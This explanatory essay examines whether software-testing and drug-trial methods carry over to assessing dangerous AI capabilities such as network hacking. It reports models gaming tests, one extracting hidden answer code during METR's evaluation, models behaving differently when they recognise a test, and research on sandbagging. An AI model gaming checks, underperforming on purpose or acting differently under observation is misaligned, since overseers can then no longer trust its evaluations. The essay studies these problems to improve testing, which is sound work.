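# Where software-testing and drug-safety precedents break down for AI capability assessment

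## What do software testing and drug approval take for granted?

Capability assessment tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, especially what it could do that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. It differs from testing what a model tends to do, because a model may be able to write a computer virus and still refuse nearly every request for one. The models are general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which take instructions in ordinary language and can attempt almost any task that someone can describe. Developers, government institutes and independent groups assess them before release. If a model is very good at hacking, for example, its developer may train it to refuse certain requests from the public, or delay its release.

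People who want stricter testing of AI models often point to software engineering and medicine. Software engineers have always tested their programs. Drug makers work under approval regulation, which means a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted the results of required tests. It makes sense to build on that experience, but the methods of both fields rely on facts about programs and drugs, some of which may not hold for AI models.

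### One capability assessment, step by step

An example is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for advanced AI. Anthropic announced the model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

An assessment of this kind starts from a threat model, a stated account of who could cause which harm, and by what steps, with the model's help. The threat here was an attacker who already has access to a company's network and relies on the model to carry out the rest of the attack. The Institute tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests only one skill, and a real attack takes dozens of steps.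 The Institute therefore also built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial scouting to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

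Those numbers depend partly on choices the testers made. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers put it inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They use the term elicitation for getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. The Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word) per attempt, and the model's results kept improving up to that limit. The Institute expects that a larger budget would have improved them further. Someone with more money or skill might therefore get better results from the same model later, and the difference between those results and the test's is the elicitation gap.

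The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because it had no human defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access. The tests do not show whether it could beat a well-defended one. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. The Institute did not treat this as strong evidence that the model would be bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

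### Testing a program

The basic unit of software testing is the test case, which pairs an input with the result the program should produce. For example, to test a function that counts the days between two dates, a tester might enter 28 February and 1 March 2024 and expect the answer 2, because 2024 was a leap year. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, in this case the calendar.

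In scripted testing, the tester writes the cases and their expected results in advance, and a machine can then rerun them on every new version of the program. In exploratory testing, the tester uses the result of each test to design the next. If a leap-year function gets 2024 right, she might try 1900, which was not a leap year although it is divisible by four. If the function gets that wrong, she will test other century years. Most serious projects use scripted tests to catch old mistakes that come back and exploratory tests to find new ones.

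A fuzzing tool automatically feeds a program huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. Fuzzing needs almost no oracle (a way to tell whether a program's output is correct), because a crash is a fault whatever the program is meant to do.

Software testers usually can't try every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros. Testers therefore sort inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and test a few from each class, with extra attention to the boundaries. Or they sample from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system receives in use, so that the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in service.

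### Testing a drug

Researchers first test a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, looking for toxic effects and signs that it does something useful. If the regulator allows trials in people, the company runs them in three phases, enrolling more people as confidence grows. The numbers below are typical for the United States but vary a lot by disease.

| Stage | Who takes part | What researchers want to learn |
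|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory tests | No people | Whether the compound is too toxic to try in humans |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether there are signs of benefit, and which side effects are common |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether the drug works better than a placebo or an existing treatment |
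| After approval | Everyone who takes the drug | Which rare or slow harms the trials missed |

Phase 3 is usually a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or the alternative, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, and a difference in their health that is too large to be chance must come from the drug. The regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) then weighs the results and approves the drug for an indication, meaning a particular medical use. Doctors may still prescribe it for something else, which is called off-label use.

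Drugs are monitored after approval because even a trial of 3,000 patients can miss rare reactions. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one person in 10,000, a trial of that size has only about a one in four chance of including at least one case. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Reports to VAERS, an American database of suspected reactions to vaccines, helped researchers discover cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Health authorities responded with a warning and new dosing advice for the group most at risk, males aged 12 to 17.

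### Who makes the comparison

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which companies would release new AI models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Mythos had alarmed Washington with its ability to find and exploit security holes. The government was already testing models by agreement with their developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

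CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the industry and parts of the White House opposed the licensing idea, and the order that Trump signed on 2 June left it out. The idea still has support. In October 2026 the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a podcast that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA. He said a process like that "seems like the very least we should have for AI", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

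Hassett's phrase "proven safe" slightly misdescribes drug approval, because the FDA does not prove that drugs are safe. Many chemotherapy drugs are poisons, and the FDA approves them because their expected benefit outweighs their harm for patients with a given cancer at a given dose. That comparison can't be made without specifying the patient, the dose and the disease. Anyone who wants an AI model "proven safe" in the same way would have to specify the use and the users, and a general-purpose model has no settled list of either.

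Weidinger and colleagues borrow more cautiously from drug, aircraft and car safety in arguing that AI testing should become a mature science. They take from these fields that tests should track real-world risks, that people should keep revising what they measure, and that this work needs institutions with money and authority. In car safety, for example, the industry at first blamed accidents on drivers, then began to judge vehicles by their "crashworthiness", and European rules later widened that idea to cover pedestrians and cyclists.

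They also acknowledge limits to the comparison. Although people use drugs and computers for unplanned purposes too, developers design generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure. The same input can lead to different outputs, and people may talk to a chatbot for months, with effects that no single exchange would show. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people and systems interact.

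Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) draws on independent experts in eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. In aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, the experts found strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance but costs a lot and adapts slowly. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where what is being tested is closely tied to a changing environment, tests serve more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement. The pharmaceutical case also suggested that a heavy emphasis on testing before release may weaken monitoring afterwards.

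Microsoft concludes that "no analogy perfectly fits the AI context", and it finds genome editing and nanoscience the most instructive for general-purpose technology. In both fields, experts find it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract, and the risks are easier to assess once the technology has a particular use. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in flexible rules, which is a reason to read its preference for them with some care. But its observation about general-purpose technology is the same as the point about chemotherapy, and it holds up well enough without Microsoft's authority.

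### When does a likeness support a conclusion?

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse called the properties two things share their positive analogy and the properties on which they differ their negative analogy. There are usually also properties nobody has checked yet, which she called the neutral analogy, and people argue about these. If the shared properties bring a further property with them in the first case, it is reasonable to expect that property in the second.

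In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned by analogy that because the other planets circle the sun and take their light from it, as the Earth does, it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had inhabitants. The similarities were real, but they weren't the ones that make a planet habitable.

The best-known argument from drugs to AI has the same form. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) responds to the complaint that doctors should not rely on AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. As Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct his reply in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, much medical knowledge has the same limitation. It is associationist, because researchers establish that a drug and a recovery go together; atheoretic, because the evidence does not depend on a theory of why they do; and opaque, because the mechanism is often unknown.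 Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Researchers instead run randomised trials, which show whether a drug works without showing how. AI systems also learn statistical patterns, without an explicit theory, inside networks that nobody can read, so on this reconstruction trials should be able to establish whether they are reliable too.

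There is decent evidence that a trial can show how well an AI system performs without anyone understanding its network. Ratti and Zuchowski cite a trial by Lång and colleagues (2023), which randomly assigned 80,033 women in a breast-screening programme to have their scans read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and using the AI system considerably reduced the staff's workload.

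Ratti and Zuchowski nevertheless think that the argument claims too much. It compares two complicated processes, developing a drug and building an AI system, rather than two objects with a list of traits. More seriously, the three properties do not imply that trials will work, even for drugs. Medicine learned from long practice that trials work despite them. The argument therefore supports at most a research strategy, not a prediction about AI. Trials have succeeded against similar difficulties in medicine, so it is worth trying to develop something like them for AI. Ratti and Zuchowski call this a generative analogy. Their model for it is the work of the physicist George Gamow, who in the 1950s treated the link between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, in which a four-letter alphabet had to be translated into a twenty-letter one. The idea led to a great deal of fruitful research,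 although the code Gamow proposed was wrong.

Ratti and Zuchowski would carry over to AI what a series of drug trials produces, more than the trial itself. They draw on work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who hold that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents". A drug heals only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, and drug developers gradually search for those conditions and for the limits beyond which the treatment stops being useful. Kimmelman and London call the drug, together with these conditions and limits, an intervention ensemble. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a counterpart for AI, the learning ensemble, which would record the circumstances in which a system works (its users, hardware and data), the measures of its performance and its intended uses. A hospital could then check whether its own circumstances fall within those limits.

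The reply seems right and can be taken further. Doctors need trials because drugs are opaque, but trials succeed because the dose is fixed, the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, and somebody can count the outcomes. The breast-screening system met all of these conditions because it had one task and one kind of patient. Judging a borrowed method therefore means finding the conditions that make it work in its original field and checking whether AI models meet them. Where they don't, the next step is to check whether the original field has ever managed without those conditions, as it sometimes has.

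### Four shared assumptions

In their simplest form, scripted software tests and drug trials rest on the same four assumptions. Practitioners in both fields know these assumptions are simplifications and have partial remedies for some of them.

**Both fields assume that the property belongs to the object and that a good test reveals it.** The date function either handles leap years or it doesn't, whoever runs the test. A drug at a given dose lowers blood pressure by a certain amount in a certain kind of patient, and a more skilful research team will measure that amount more precisely without making the drug any stronger. The assumption already holds less well for drugs under the intervention ensemble, which ties the effect to the conditions of treatment. It holds much less well for Mythos Preview, which got further into the simulated network the more tokens it could use. Two competent teams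 with different token limits would therefore have reported different abilities for the same model.

**The sample represents actual use.** Both fields use the same arithmetic. If n independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which is one in 1,000 for 3,000 clean runs of a program or 3,000 patients without a certain reaction. This bound holds only if the trials are drawn from the conditions of actual use, and those can change. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a system that learns to recognise COVID-19 from its early symptoms and gets worse as the virus mutates and the symptoms change. For general-purpose models, the problem arises even before conditions change, because nobody has a list of uses to sample from. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is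 how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

**Harm arises in the intended use.** A bug in accounting software hurts the company using it to do its accounts, and a drug that damages the liver does so in patients who take it as prescribed. A tester who runs the product as its makers intended therefore has a fair chance of finding the harm. Both fields have exceptions, since security engineers test software against deliberate attacks and regulators worry about the abuse of painkillers. In capability assessment, misuse is the normal case. The harm in the Institute's threat model comes from someone who wants to cause it, and the skill that lets a model break into a network also helps a defender find the vulnerability first.

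**The item tested is the item shipped.** A software company can check, bit for bit, that the program it releases is the one that passed, and a drug manufacturer has to keep making the same compound to the same standard. But AI developers save many checkpoints of a model, each a version of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and several checkpoints may carry the same product name. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint that was also called Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier checkpoint, and "Cooling Tower", which no previous model had completed, in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the difference, but the Institute treats it as a real change in what the model can do.

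## Can a test show what a model is unable to do?

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't show that the model lacks one. Mythos Preview demonstrated that it could take over the whole simulated network by doing so. The failures of earlier models were much less conclusive, because those models may have lacked the skill or may have needed more tokens, better tools or another ten attempts. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software around 1970, when he observed that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

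But release decisions often depend on the negative result. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the inference behind the major developers' safety plans. If testers can't get a model to do well on the test tasks, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. That follows only if the testers tried hard enough, and nobody has a good way to tell how much effort is enough.

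### Why effort is unlike a dose

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability because it depends on how much work testers do, and how much the developer lets them do, to draw out the model's best performance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which this work, called elicitation, improved results about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

Drug researchers have a similar problem when they look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. In the traditional design for cancer drugs, three patients take a low dose. If none has a severe reaction, three new patients take a higher dose. If one has a severe reaction, three more patients take the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has one. Once two patients have had severe reactions to a dose, the researchers stop and settle on a lower one.

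The design is crude, because a dose that would severely harm half of all patients still has about a one in six chance of passing. But the researchers control the dose, expect harm to increase with it, and know when it is too high.

Elicitation effort has no such scale. A better prompt, a web browser, 50 attempts and a thousand training examples have no common unit, so testers can't just increase effort until something happens. If they raise the token budget until the score stops rising, a new tool may still raise it further. Nobody knows the maximum, because people keep inventing techniques, sometimes after a model's release.

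Drug developers sometimes search in more than one dimension, as when they look for a safe pair of doses for two cancer drugs used together, which takes a more complicated trial design. They also leave margins for what they don't know. FDA guidance suggests starting the first trial in people at no more than a tenth of the dose that animal tests indicate would be harmless. AI testers could similarly require a model to score well below the level that worries them. But to set that margin, they would need to know the size of the elicitation gap, and the evidence from 2026 suggests it varies enormously.

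### More attempts

A single failed attempt reveals little about whether a model would succeed over repeated attempts. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, a tester who tries once will most likely record a failure. But the chance that the model fails 20 independent attempts in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so someone who can try 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Twenty straight failures are better evidence of inability than one, but by the 3/n rule they let the tester be 95% confident only that the model succeeds less than about 15% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, the model would fail all twenty attempts with a probability of 82%, and an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

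These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the model has some chance of solving the task. An average score is not enough to establish the second assumption, because a model might score 10% by always solving one task in ten and never solving the others. Repeated attempts would then not improve its results.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), where a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Extra submissions raised the average score by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions in many subjects. On FrontierMath, 90% of the gain came within three submissions, after which the models mostly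 repeated themselves.

The researchers also calculated the solve rate if they split one token budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved when any run solved it. The rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, and some of the newest models did worse than with a single long run. The 88% figure is therefore a reason to distrust small samples, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular task.

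Extra attempts also help only if somebody can recognise a success. When the researchers told models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, resubmission added 25 points, compared with 9 when they didn't. A hacker usually knows whether he has broken in, but someone who gets laboratory instructions from a model may have to carry them out to find out whether they work, which is slow and expensive. So the right number of attempts for a test depends on the threat model.

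### More tokens

McFadyen and colleagues also gave the models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget (or the top of the usual range) to the larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
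| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains are averages over models that differed a lot, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large budgets there, so the budgets less than doubled. HealthBench is the exception, because its score barely moved even though its budget grew more than 600 times. The explanation in AISI's *More compute, more capability* is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

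Hacking fits that description well. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

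That last pattern makes inability hard to show. If each doubling brings the same gain, the curve has no natural stopping point, and each further step costs twice as much as the one before. The costs also fall more heavily on testers than on attackers. A run with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, but an assessment needs many tasks and several runs of each, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

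A test with a small token budget also misses the most worrying abilities first, because these are the ones needed for the longest tasks. AISI found that, at least in hacking and software engineering, the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for the same task. No model completed the 20-hour attack in "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens.

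The token limit greatly affects the headline figures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI has kept the smaller limit for tracking progress because without it the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The smaller limit is sensible for comparing models, but the resulting horizon is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

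Other evidence suggests that extra tokens can bring little improvement. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget on its software tasks from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed (METR, 2026). *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined AI agents assigned to improve other models by further training. With about 14 million extra tokens, the agents solved only one more problem on the hardest benchmark, which could easily have been luck. They refined their initial strategy but didn't find a better one. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gains shrank until it became more efficient to start again than to continue.

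AISI hopes to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the budget grows. That would be better than an arbitrary limit. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that a plateau may reflect the test's setup rather than the model. They used a single simple scaffold throughout, and with a different one, the model might have kept solving harder tasks as the budget grew.

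### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for it on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

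With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, a summary replaces the earlier part. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
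|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort looks like a drug dose, but scores in the Standard harness don't rise steadily with it. Going from none to low halved the score, although chance may explain part of the drop. The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. With effort at none, the model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Higher spending doesn't explain the difference, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

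OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

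ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the memory tools its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, soon confused the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. For a dangerous ability, the higher of a model's two scores is the one that matters, because an attacker will use whichever harness works.

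The choice of scaffold doesn't always make this much difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this.

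By contrast, METR tested its own plain scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex, the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the success rate by no more than 8 percentage points.

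One plausible explanation is that all of these programming scaffolds worked reasonably well, whereas the Standard harness took away something Astra relied on. If so, testers may be able to avoid the worst underestimates by matching the conditions under which a developer trained its model. But they can't know in advance whether a scaffold is good, and they couldn't have told from the scores in the Standard column that a score near 100% was possible.

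### When a score is too high

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. This was hard to establish when METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task rules out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

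METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal practice, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

Counting cheating as failure is the cautious choice for a lower bound, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks where it most needed them. Counting the runs as successes mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to find a hole in the test, though the second ability should interest anyone worried about hacking.

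METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR therefore based its claim about what the model could not do largely on evidence from outside its own test.

Other testers have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Decoder reports that in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute has people read the transcripts so that cheating doesn't inflate its published results. This review presumably gets harder as runs stretch to tens of millions of tokens.

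In drug trials, some patients also take another medicine, and researchers can count them as failures, leave them out, or use their results as recorded. The international guideline ICH E9(R1) (2019) tells researchers to decide beforehand, because each choice answers a different question. AI testers can also decide beforehand how to score cheating, and METR already has a standard rule. But a rule fixed in advance won't recover the missing data from the long tasks.

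### How much access testers get

Testers can only use the techniques that the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings and train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and change all of its internal states and decide exactly what the further training rewards.

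Deeper access gives testers more ways to find an ability, so they are less likely to miss one. It also increases the risk that company secrets leak or that someone misuses a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of this added risk with secure interfaces, temporary accounts and legal agreements, as companies in other industries do.

Testers also need information and time. If they know what tools the released product will have, for example, they can give the model the same ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most assessments. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In so short a time, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely build a new scaffold or repeat a run that went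 wrong.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. They suggest black-box access with minimal information for minor updates and low-risk models. The deepest level may suit models with a step change in ability, or cases where the decision to release depends on the results. A claim that a model is unable to do something dangerous usually belongs with these cases, but testers rarely get the deepest access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. This is generous access by current standards, but it all counts as black-box in this scheme. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

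### What a low score could mean

Suppose that testers with a reasonable budget and decent access still get a low score. There are several possible reasons:

- The model can't do the task.
- The testers didn't bring out the ability, as with Astra in the Standard harness.
- The test is broken. When METR tried Claude Code and Codex, its scoring software at first rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.
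- The model didn't try. It may have refused because of its safety training, or recognised that it was in a test and behaved differently.

Testers can't tell from the score alone which of these explanations is right, but they can check some of them directly. They can read transcripts to find refusals and scoring errors, and they can ask the developer for a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The last explanation is harder to exclude, because testers have reason to doubt any behaviour they see from a model that can tell when it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment a good deal.

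### What drug trials do about negative results

In medicine, too, a negative result may not show that a treatment is ineffective. Suppose a company tests a new antidepressant and the patients who take it do no better than those on a placebo. The drug may not work, but many people with depression improve on a placebo, and even effective antidepressants often fail to beat one in individual trials. Patients may also have skipped their pills, or the researchers may have enrolled people who were not very ill. A trial can even miss an effect because it has too few patients, which is a serious difficulty for trials that measure how much a model helps people.

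The international guideline ICH E10 (2000) therefore considers whether a trial has assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The clearest way to demonstrate this is to add a third group of patients who take an established drug as a positive control. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial was capable of finding an effect, so the new drug's failure is evidence against it. If neither beats the placebo, the trial itself has failed and provides little information about the new drug.

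In AI testing, a positive control is a model known to have the ability being tested because researchers trained it in. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to have abilities that ordinary prompts did not bring out, then tried several ways to recover them. On multiple-choice questions, better prompting recovered the abilities, but steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs) did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered the ability in the type of model the researchers had designed to make recovery hardest.

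A tester who could only send prompts would have wrongly concluded that the last model was unable to do the programming task. Further training requires at least grey-box access. Without that access, a tester can still use a positive control to find out how much the available methods miss, which most published assessments do not report.

Testers can sometimes use a stronger model as a positive control. If it completes a task in the same harness and on the same budget, the task is possible and the harness is good enough for at least one model. On "The Last Ones", for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the end, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview finished, which makes their explanation more plausible. But the method works only for models that are behind the best, and people mostly want to know about the newest one,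 which has no stronger model to serve as its control.

### Is a positive control enough?

A drug trial needs a control that resembles the drug under test. If a very powerful painkiller beats a placebo, researchers have not shown that their trial could detect a mild one. Similarly, a planted ability may be easier to recover than one acquired in ordinary training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this may be true of its own planted abilities, and that ten models and one team of testers are too few for any statistical guarantee.

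A control also covers only the kind of gap its makers created. If testers recover a planted ability to answer multiple-choice questions, they have good evidence that they can find hidden knowledge, but little evidence about whether a model could break into a network if it had 100 million tokens and a better memory. They would need another control for that, and a skill that takes 20 hours of human work to exercise is hard to plant.

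The most serious difficulty is that drug trials and AI capability assessments have to support different claims. A drug company tests one dose on one schedule, and if the drug fails, the conclusion applies only to that treatment. Nobody has to show that it would fail at every dose and in every combination with other drugs. But a claim that a model is unable to help with an attack covers anything that anyone might do with the model. Even a perfect positive control would show only that the testers' methods work on abilities of a certain kind, and it couldn't rule out a better method that nobody has tried.

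I think that the answer is to make a smaller claim.

Testers can't show that nobody will ever get a model to do something, but they may be able to show that a certain kind of attacker couldn't. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for misuse if the testers have an advantage over the attackers. For example, testers might have permission to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and to train it further, while the public can only send prompts through a service the developer monitors. If the testers fail, less well-equipped people will probably fail too. The argument weakens if the attacker is a government with more money and skill than the testers, or if someone steals the model.

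Testing a model with more resources than a human attacker would have doesn't work at all for the danger that the model might cause harm on its own initiative. That danger involves no attacker, so testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify a claim to have done so.

Adequate elicitation is one of three assumptions they think developers make about existing models. Another is that the threat model is complete, so testers have considered every route to serious harm. The third is that the test tasks are valid proxies, so a model that fails the test must also fail at the dangerous task. "Cooling Tower" shows how this third assumption can fail, because an attacker who had already got past the office-computing part by other means wouldn't need the model's help with it.

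Developers make further assumptions when they use tests of current models to predict what future models will be able to do. They look for precursor abilities, such as basic programming as a step towards writing sophisticated malicious code, and plan to stop when these appear. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the precursor appears early enough for somebody to notice. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can rigorously justify either assumption at present.

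Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, and have outside experts review both. Development would stop if the reasons were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so this rule could halt a great deal of AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt in any case, and people who don't favour one will probably reject the requirement to stop.

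The disclosure requirement would be useful even without an automatic halt. A developer that claims its model is unable to take over a company network would have to report that the model failed in, say, ten attempts of 100 million tokens each, with its refusals removed and after further training, and that the same methods had recovered a planted ability of similar difficulty. It would also have to explain why it expects attackers to have no better methods.

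## Can testing be thorough when the input is ordinary language?

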